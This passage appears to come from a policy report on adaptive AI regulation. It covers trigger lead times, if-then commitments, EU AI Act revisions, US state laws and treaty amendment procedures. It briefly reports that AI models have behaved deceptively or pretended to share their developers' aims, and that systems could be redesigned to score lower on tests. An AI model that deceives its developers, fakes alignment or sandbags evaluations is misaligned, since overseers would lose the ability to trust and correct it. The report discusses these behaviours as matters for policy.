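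2. They work out where present policy will fall short. The sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 a year from 1990 onwards. A higher sea means more closures.
3. They list possible actions. London can raise the river walls upstream, so that the Barrier can stay open on more high tides. It can also raise the defences downstream, improve the Barrier or build a new one.
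4. They estimate when each action will stop being enough, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its "sell-by date". The date depends on the scenario and only has to be roughly right, such as "in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60".
5. They join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one no longer works. Some choices rule out others. In the paper's Dutch example, installing bigger pumps to hold a lake at its present level rules out raising the lake to store more fresh water.
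6. They pick a few preferred pathways that suit people with different priorities. The first Thames plan favoured either improving the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach.
7. They decide what to monitor and which values will trigger a change. The Thames plan has ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding.
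8. They write a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that the agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. It keeps the planned heights of the defences fixed and changes only the dates by which London needs them. The first full review, which the agency finished in 2023, changed several dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records:

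| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise the defences downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide what will replace or improve the Barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have that solution working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The review also reopened options that the first plan had ranked lower, because all the options now appeared to have similar costs and benefits. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the model behind the earlier date for the upstream walls. The model simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each, accounting for sea level, storm surges, river flow and forecast accuracy. It also includes tidal cycles that peak every few years, which would push closures over the limit sooner than the average rise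 in sea level alone would.

The same indicator had already given a misleading signal. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that closures passed 50 for the first time in the very wet winter of 2013–14, and that London's mayor called for a review of the flood plans. But the limit applies to the average, and one stormy winter does not establish a trend. Averaging over several years prevents such false alarms but delays the signal. If closures rise steadily, a five-year average shows the level of two years earlier. That two-year lag hardly matters for a plan that runs to 2100, but it would hide four doublings of an AI capability that doubles every six months.

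The 2023 dates may already be wrong. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency was using it more than expected and now expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does take that long, the government should have decided in 2020 to have one by 2050, and would need to decide by 2030 to have one by 2060. A decision in 2040 would produce a barrier in 2070. Even with a lead time of 20 years, the lower end of the range in GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), a decision in 2040 would be in time only for 2060.

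The plan has still done better than a fixed one. The agency noticed the problem about three years after its last update, early enough to bring the decision forward. Nobody can prove that the method caused this, because a proper test would need a second plan running in parallel, as Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge. London also has advantages that an AI regulator lacks, since the sea rises slowly and companies can't manipulate its level the way they can redesign an AI system to score lower. Even so, the planners at first allowed only a third to a half of the time that the downstream work needed. An AI regulator who similarly took 36 months instead of 18 would need a trigger at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth.

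### If-then commitments for AI

The best-known triggers in AI policy are those in if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky set out the general case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government names a capability that would be dangerous without certain protections, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, and promises to have those protections in place if a model gains that capability. In a second paper, Karnofsky (2024) added that the promise includes delaying the model if necessary, and discussed which capabilities could serve as "tripwires".

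This approach is appealing because people who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks a dangerous capability is decades away expects the commitment to impose no burden for decades, while someone who expects the capability next year gets protection next year. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

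Others have proposed making such commitments binding. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for the most powerful states to sign an agreement that takes effect if advanced models show "red-line" capabilities. The proposal builds on a paper in Science in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended if-then commitments. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules as a more flexible alternative to ordinary regulation, because a legislature can pass them before it knows whether it will need them.

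It is easy to agree on a trigger in advance, when the signatories have not yet had to give anything up, but once it occurs they may decide that it was too strict. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that this has in effect already happened. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. Nobody made that commitment in 2020, and it is easy to pick triggers in hindsight. People may also have learned that mild forms of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sounded. The example is still a good reason to write triggers down, since a company that wants to abandon a published trigger at least has to explain why.

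In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggest a different trigger, under which some duties would begin only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply enough. A legislature could pass a demanding reporting duty today that takes effect when software can prepare the reports at a small fraction of their present cost. Companies that object to a rule mainly because of its burden would then have less reason to oppose it.

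Delaying a duty until compliance is cheap enough makes most sense when the duty is mostly paperwork. Cheap compliance and danger both depend on progress in AI, and the danger may come first, in which case the duty starts too late. Someone also has to certify that the cost has fallen far enough, and the companies that know the cost best would gain from exaggerating it. To avoid relying on their figures, a regulator could have an independent body test the available compliance software on a sample of real cases. A latest start date would limit the delay if that body never certified the drop in cost.

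### When progress leaves too little warning

A commenter on the treaty proposal asked whether it meant that countries should "race to the brink" and hope they could stop. The lead-time formula gives this worry some support. If a capability doubled every month and the response took 18 months, the trigger would have to be set at about 1/262,000 of the dangerous level. No test could reliably measure a level that low, and AI systems might already have passed any level low enough to be safe.

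One option is to respond faster. If officials could act within a month, the trigger in the same example could be set at half the dangerous level. Governments can do much of the preparation before they know exactly what the danger will be, including the recruitment, secure testing and legal powers that Winter and Bullock want them to arrange in advance. An early trigger could start this work, and a later one could bring restrictions into force. The early trigger can be sensitive, because a false alarm would waste only some staff time and money.

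Even with preparation, courts or legislatures may take months. A second reply is to make developers wait. A rule could require a developer to test a model at each planned increase in scale and forbid the next increase until the regulator has examined the results. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap on scaling works in a similar way. Under such a rule, the length of the regulator's decision no longer matters for safety, because the developer may not scale up further in the meantime. The trigger only has to be low enough to allow for the capability that a single step can add. If one step can multiply capability by at most four, a trigger at one quarter of the dangerous level is low enough, even if the regulator takes a year to decide.

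This works only if the regulator can enforce the pause and knows the largest possible jump. A developer might improve a model without increasing its scale, for example by giving it better tools, so those changes would have to count as steps too. Pausing one developer also does not stop a rival abroad from reaching the dangerous level first.

When a single failure would be irreparable and might come without warning, a legislature can reverse the trigger by imposing the restriction now and lifting it when a developer produces specified evidence of safety. A slow or missing measurement then delays the technology instead of the protection. The drawback is needless restriction if the danger was never real, and it grows with every month the evidence takes. The legislature therefore has to name evidence that a careful developer could actually produce, or else recognize that the restriction is in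 practice a ban and debate it as one.

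## Deciding who may change the rules within a country

When a review shows that a rule is wrong, someone needs the legal power to replace it. A country can give that power to several kinds of body, each with its own weaknesses. All are open to capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulators.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Who can overrule it | How companies might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
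| Legislature | Months at best, often years | Few specialists | Voters, and sometimes courts | Lobbying and campaign money |
| Agency | Months | Specialists, if it can afford them | Legislators, ministers and courts | It needs their data and hires from the same pool of staff |
| Court | Often years, and only after someone sues | Generalist judges with detailed facts | Higher courts and legislators | They can afford more litigation |
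| Standards body | Often years | Engineers, many of them from industry | Few people outside it | They supply many of its experts |
| Licensed private verifier | Weeks or months | Specialists at market salaries | The government that licenses it | They pay its fees |

A fast body is useful only if it is right often enough. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to law. An agency that took 8 months per attempt would, on average, reach a right rule sooner than a legislature that took 40 months and was always right, provided that more than one in five of the agency's attempts were right. An agency that must rely on companies for information could fall below that rate.

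### What the European Commission may change alone

The AI Act splits the power to revise between the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the EU's legislators. The Commission can amend some parts through "delegated acts", a form of delegated authority that the EU treaties allow only for the non-essential parts of a law. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), divides the main changes like this:

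| Change | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Move the compute threshold for "systemic risk" | A delegated act |
| Treat one model as a systemic risk although it falls below the threshold | A Commission decision |
| Add a high-risk use in an area already on the list, such as employment | A delegated act, if the use is at least as risky as those already listed |
| Remove a high-risk use | A delegated act, if no significant risk remains and overall protection does not fall |
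| Add a whole new area of high-risk use | New legislation |
| Ban another practice | New legislation |
| Cover companies instead of models | New legislation |
| Change the start dates or the maximum fines | New legislation |

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either one stops the act. Either can also revoke at any time the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

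The Commission can decide much faster about a single model. If a company builds a dangerous model with little computation, the Commission can designate the model a systemic risk without changing the threshold. This fixes one of the main faults of compute thresholds, as long as the Commission learns about the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert it. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

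By the end of July 2026, two years after the Act became law, the Commission had not changed the threshold, though the Act's drafters might have expected it to. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the number "when necessary" and gives better algorithms as a reason, but it sets no date.

Article 112 does set dates for reviews:

- Every year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices.
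- By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the Act needs new high-risk areas, different transparency duties or better supervision.
- Also by August 2028, it must assess whether its own AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources.
- By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must review the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate.
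- By August 2031, it must assess how well authorities have enforced the Act.

These clauses only require reviews, and full reviews are four years apart. A capability that doubles every six months would grow 256-fold between them. The yearly review is better suited to AI, but it covers only two lists, and the Commission can amend only one of them by itself.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

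When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It had no good way to handle general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and form the basis of thousands of products. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) disputes the common story that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise in November 2022. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that was among those that pointed out the gap in August 2021.

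Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested separate treatment for such models that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Council had agreed on some duties for their developers by about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Parliament added a stricter, tiered set of duties in June 2023, and the two institutions reached a deal in December. Under the deal, every developer would have to document its models, with lighter duties for open-source ones. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers.

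Uuk presents this as evidence that European lawmaking can adapt. The negotiators filled an important gap, but they were rewriting a draft, which is much easier than amending a law that companies have already adapted to. The process was also slow. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, five years after the warning. Winter and Bullock add that some choices from the original design are now hard to change, such as the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them.

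The Act leaves the details of these duties to a Code of Practice, which is easier to revise. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and a company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

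The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code without a vote in Parliament. The Code was supposed to serve until formal technical standards were ready, but the Commission is delaying those standards to see how the Code works first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Companies will therefore rely for longer on a document that no legislature has approved.

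### The Omnibus of 2026

The Commission proposed its first large revision of the Act on 19 November 2025, in a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It became law on 27 July 2026:

| | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts | Rules apply from August 2027 | August 2028 |
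| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 could come from elsewhere in the Commission.

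The official reason for the delay was that public authorities and standards bodies were not ready. Technical standards that companies could follow to comply were due in August 2025, but the newsletter adamleonsmith reported that the European standards organisations had postponed them until 2026. The Commission then missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, this was its second missed deadline, and several member states had not yet chosen bodies to enforce the rules.

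The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules begin to apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other help were available, and in any case by December 2027 or August 2028. The Parliament and the Council removed this trigger and kept only the two dates. Companies now know when the rules start, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner. The trigger would also have let some companies gain by working slowly on the standards, because companies supply many of the people who write them.

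The delay will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies now have 16 more months to put stand-alone systems on the market under this exemption.

### Was it learning or retreat?

Supporters can describe the Omnibus as an example of an adaptive procedure. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to experience with the parts of the Act that already applied and finds that delays to standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also consulted widely, receiving 513 responses to one call for evidence. Lawmakers were willing to tighten the Act as well, adding the new ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's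 *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had undressed people in photographs at users' request. The ban takes effect within about a year of that scandal, mainly because a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament.

Critics can point out that European leaders had decided on the direction before most of this evidence existed. A Council statement on the EU diplomatic service's page *Artificial Intelligence* traces the Omnibus to reports on Europe's weak competitiveness and to a call by heads of government in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". American pressure may also have contributed. The Commission did no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. But an obvious alternative was to delay only the duties that depended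 on standards. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum does not quantify the harm that unregulated systems might do during the delay.

The two readings are compatible, because the Commission had learned something, but only about how ready people were to apply the rules. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so nobody could know whether they prevented harm or were too strict. Evidence about readiness supports delaying the rules more than weakening them. The delay also resulted from failures by public bodies, none of which faced consequences for it. If the next set of standards is also late, lawmakers will have the same reason to postpone the rules again.

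Colorado went further with its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, and required many of them to assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with stated reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to do so in the spring of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they only postponed the start to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the Act with a narrower law that focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision and letting them challenge the result. The new law applies from January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original Act.

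In the favourable reading, Colorado saw that its law was hard to comply with and worked out a simpler one with the people it affected. Polis already had doubts the day he signed it, well before the federal government sued, so federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation. In the other reading, companies that disliked the law kept postponing it until they got a weaker one. The 2024 Act never applied, so legislators had no evidence of how much discrimination it would have prevented. They had heard a lot about its burdens, because companies feel those while they prepare to comply. People whom an automated system unfairly rejects often do not know it, and a law cannot help them find out until it applies.

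A legislature can reduce this imbalance by starting the reporting duties on time even when it postpones the rest. Lawmakers in Colorado would then have had some evidence about automated decisions by the spring of 2026, and those in Europe before December 2027.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the state's administration advises on changes to the law's definitions and the legislature decides whether to make them. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider federal and international definitions, how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, and how easily outsiders can check.

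The department then sends its recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. Even if legislators agree at once, an ordinary California bill passed during 2027 does not take effect until January 2028. SB 53 keeps more power with elected legislators than SB 1047 would have, but one drawback is a year's delay in making corrections.

New York gave officials more power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The final version creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. From January 2027, large developers must register with the office, pay for its work and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can write regulations and publishes a yearly report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation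 and $3 million for later ones.

The power to write regulations lets the office clarify duties or ask for better reports without waiting for a new law. But a New York agency generally cannot contradict a number in a statute by regulation, so the office will find it easier to improve the evidence than to change who is covered. The fees also make its budget more secure than the federal testing centre's.

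### China's interim measures

Government agencies alone wrote China's rules for chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in April 2023, and with six other government bodies it issued the final Interim Measures for generative AI services in July. They took effect on 15 August, only four months after the draft. The agencies also made large changes to the draft. It would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large model can do. Under the final version, companies must take effective steps to improve the data, and systems that they do not offer to the public are exempt.

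The agencies made this sensible correction quickly, before the mistake could do any harm, and they didn't need an elected body's approval. But the same measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and citizens who object cannot vote the regulators out or expect a court to strike the rule down. Officials could extend censorship just as quickly as they corrected the mistake. Although the measures are called "interim", they have no expiry date that would limit this power.

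### Proposals in the US Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that investigations will come before legislation. House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

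The main proposals would put the power in different hands:

| Proposal | Who would act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | NIST | Develop safety standards that companies would have to meet |
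| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Protect the public from AI risks; advanced development would pause until the agency exists |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills from both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, would require independent audits and incident reports. Trahan's November rewrite would add audits for AI systems that help build their own successors with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues describe. Trahan has published a summary of the changes, but the full text was not out by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

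Two of these bills would give the strongest power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. This allows fast action but also makes it easy for a president to misuse the power or prevent its use.

### Private verifiers

Some writers would give part of the job to private organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

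1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
3. Each AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and it can choose which.
4. The regulators compete, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

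In this system, the government would change the goals, while the private regulators would keep changing the methods. That could make T, the time to correction, very short for technical details. It could also ease the shortage of experts in government, because private regulators can pay market salaries.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify it, and certification would protect it from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. But Winter and Bullock point out that fear of such lawsuits is one of companies' main reasons to be careful. The scheme improves safety only if the private body demands at least as much care as the lawsuits would have.

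In both versions, the people who judge a company depend on it for income. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false readings under that arrangement. Credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Assigning auditors at random helped in Gujarat, but it does not fit regulatory markets easily because it removes the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. A government could let companies choose their verifier but pay the verifier from a common fund, retest some of the models itself, and publish how often each verifier was wrong.

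Judging verifiers by results is also hard when the harm is a rare catastrophe. A government can count car crashes and withdraw a bad verifier's licence within a year or two, but it cannot wait for a biological attack to find out which verifier was careless. For such risks it would have to judge verifiers by their tests and procedures, which would require many of the experts the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

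Winter and Bullock support private verification only if a capable public office supervises it, and they note that the proposals by Ball and by Hadfield and Clark both include such an office. They add that an industry group cannot force a reckless company to follow its standards, and that companies answer to shareholders before the public.

Legislators have moved cautiously. California's SB 813, which would have given developers some legal protection if a state-approved private body certified them, did not pass in 2025. Several proposals now before Congress include independent auditors, who would check whether a company follows the rules but would not write them. Restricting auditors to this role gives up most of the speed that Hadfield and Clark hoped for, but it limits the damage a captured auditor could do.

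### Overuse and abuse of power

Critics often object that regulators given more capacity will use it too much. Winter and Bullock accept this danger, but reply that most of their proposals, such as reporting duties, testing and hiring, give officials knowledge rather than new ways to punish people. They also argue that an uninformed government will still act in an emergency, but more crudely. Their remedy for overzealous regulators is supervision by elected politicians.

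This is convincing for reporting duties, but it does not help with emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act. Winter and Bullock deliberately did not propose expanding such powers. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need to take the same steps in a real emergency. They suggest, among other things, a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

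Elected politicians can abuse their power to supervise agencies. Winter and Bullock count White House oversight of agencies among their safeguards, yet the abuse they describe came from the executive branch, and the administration also stopped the federal testing centre from publishing its assessments. Courts and legislators therefore also need to be able to check the executive. For example, a law could make every emergency order lapse after 30 days unless a judge confirms it, and require the government to publish its reasons as soon as it safely can. The judge would need to decide only whether the government has evidence of the danger that the law describes, not whether the model is safe.

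### Voters and courts

Delegation also moves decisions away from elected officials. Winter and Bullock agree that flexibility and democratic legitimacy often conflict. An agency that skips public comment can act sooner, for example, but the public loses its say. But they argue that a government without capacity is more likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as a sudden state takeover of AI development. That is a good reason to build capacity, but it leaves open how much power to delegate, since a government could hire excellent experts and still leave every decision to the legislature, as California does with its yearly recommendations.

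The European arrangement answers the objection more directly, because elected representatives can block any delegated act. Congress cannot copy it exactly, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision. Congress can still overturn a regulation, but both chambers must pass a measure and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Presidents rarely want to overturn their own administration's regulations.

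The Supreme Court has limited American agencies in other ways. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An agency that tried to regulate advanced AI under an old statute would therefore probably lose in court.

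These decisions leave more room for a new statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected a claim that Congress had delegated too much. A law that directs an agency to define "frontier model", states the purpose and lists the factors to consider would be far safer in court than a vague grant of power. Nobody can be sure how the Court would treat such a law, so Congress could also write a starting definition that stays in force if judges strike down the agency's revisions.

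### Who turns up to every revision

Flexible rules give companies more chances to weaken them. A large developer can send lawyers to every consultation, while a consumer group may have the resources for only one. The experts who understand the subject best often work in the industry or hope to work there.

Companies can influence fixed laws too. Colorado's companies won their changes from elected legislators, as did the computer industry when it got its exemption from the Audio Home Recording Act. But lobbying a legislature attracts journalists, while few people follow the work of a standards committee. An agency can make lobbying easier to see by publishing its drafts, records of its meetings with companies and its reasons for each change.

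The AI Act also bars the 60 scientists who advise on general-purpose models from having ties to the companies that supply those models. When the Commission removes a high-risk use or changes the exemptions, it cannot lower the overall level of protection. This limit makes capture less rewarding, but if the original rule was too strict, the Commission may be unable to relax it even with good evidence. The correction then has to go through the full legislative process.

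### Whether companies can plan

Companies also object that they cannot invest if the rules keep changing. A developer may commit money to a model a year or more before release, and an unexpected requirement can make the work worthless.

Unscheduled changes hurt planning most. Under the AI Act, companies normally have at least three months' notice of a delegated act, because Parliament and the Council need that time to object. California directs its Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them. Companies can prepare for revisions like these. The Omnibus, by contrast, became law six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. Companies that had waited were better off than those that had prepared on time, which had spent their money early. In Colorado, companies faced three start dates and two different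 laws in two years.

Legislators who want companies to take a deadline seriously therefore have to make it harder for themselves to postpone it. They could require a published report, at least a year before any major rule takes effect, on whether the standards, guidelines and enforcement bodies will be ready. With such a requirement, the EU would have had to discuss the missing standards in the summer of 2025, when it still had time to hurry the standards bodies or write temporary rules instead.

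## Making agreements between countries that can be renegotiated

A legislature can change a law over the objections of some of its members, but governments usually cannot change a treaty for a state that objects. Under the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the old text still applies to the others. Acceptance often requires a vote in each country's parliament.

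Suppose 20 states must all agree to a change, and each is 95 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If only two thirds had to agree, the change would almost certainly pass. Requiring unanimity also gives each state a reason to hold out until the others offer it something.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows how long it can take countries to consent to a change. In December 2012 its parties agreed on new emission limits for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment needed 144 acceptances and took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states have never formally amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty.

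Negotiators who expect to make mistakes can plan for them in three ways, all of which governments have tried. They can promise to write a new agreement later, let a majority change parts of the current one, or require each state to renew its own commitments on a schedule.

### Intelsat: a quick deal and a promise

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant thinking.

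The US Congress committed the country to a global satellite system in August 1962. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The interim agreements strongly favoured the United States. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States just over 60 percent at the start. The agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so it needed some European votes. If 60 days passed without agreement on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the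 United States could go ahead without Europe. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a commitment to negotiate definitive agreements later, with every party having a say. Those talks opened in February 1969, and Japan and Australia offered a promising compromise in 1970. Negotiators settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed.

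| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | Just over 60 percent, and never below 50.5 | At most 40 percent, however much the country used the system |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

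The renegotiation therefore took four years, and the transfer of management finished ten years after the talks began. The interim agreements stayed in force in the meantime, so the United States could have gained by stalling, and its negotiators did hope to prolong the interim period.

The United States had several reasons to give way eventually. The decisions it cared about most came early, above all choosing a type of satellite that could serve developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Everyone also expected the American lead in technology to shrink. And a global network needed other countries' cooperation, because they had to allow ground stations on their territory and had equal votes in the body that allocated radio frequencies.

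### The Montreal Protocol: new limits by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must base the change on scientific and technical assessments and try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt it. The new limits don't need to be ratified. They bind every party, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after the United Nations sends out formal notice.

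The original text also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), the first amendment, replaced that condition within three years. The majority must now include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose limits on the other.

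The parties to the Montreal Protocol have often adjusted its limits. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required them to stop by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment brought the date forward to 1996. The parties can also loosen limits, as they did in 2018 to allow for essential uses of one group of chemicals. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

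Adjustments are also fast by the standards of treaties. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed on the Beijing Amendment in 1999. Almost fourteen years later, 192 of them had ratified it, and *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013) still urged the rest to do so. Industry had meanwhile replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties could not limit these by a vote alone. They needed another amendment, which they agreed on in 2016 and which took effect in 2019 for the states that had ratified it.

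The treaty has worked well. Its scientific panel said in 2022 that the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. But the split between adjustments and amendments resembles the fault in the supercomputer controls. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if its members could adjust a compute threshold but not add another test of which models are dangerous.

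### The Paris Agreement: a schedule without a standard

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to submit a new climate pledge every five years. Each pledge is meant to go further than the last, but every government decides what to promise, and the others cannot reject a weak pledge. The agreement also does not legally require governments to meet their pledges.

Only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges. By the climate summit that November, the UN's climate secretariat had counted new pledges from 113. It projected that if countries kept their pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be about 12 percent below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of around 60 percent over the same period.

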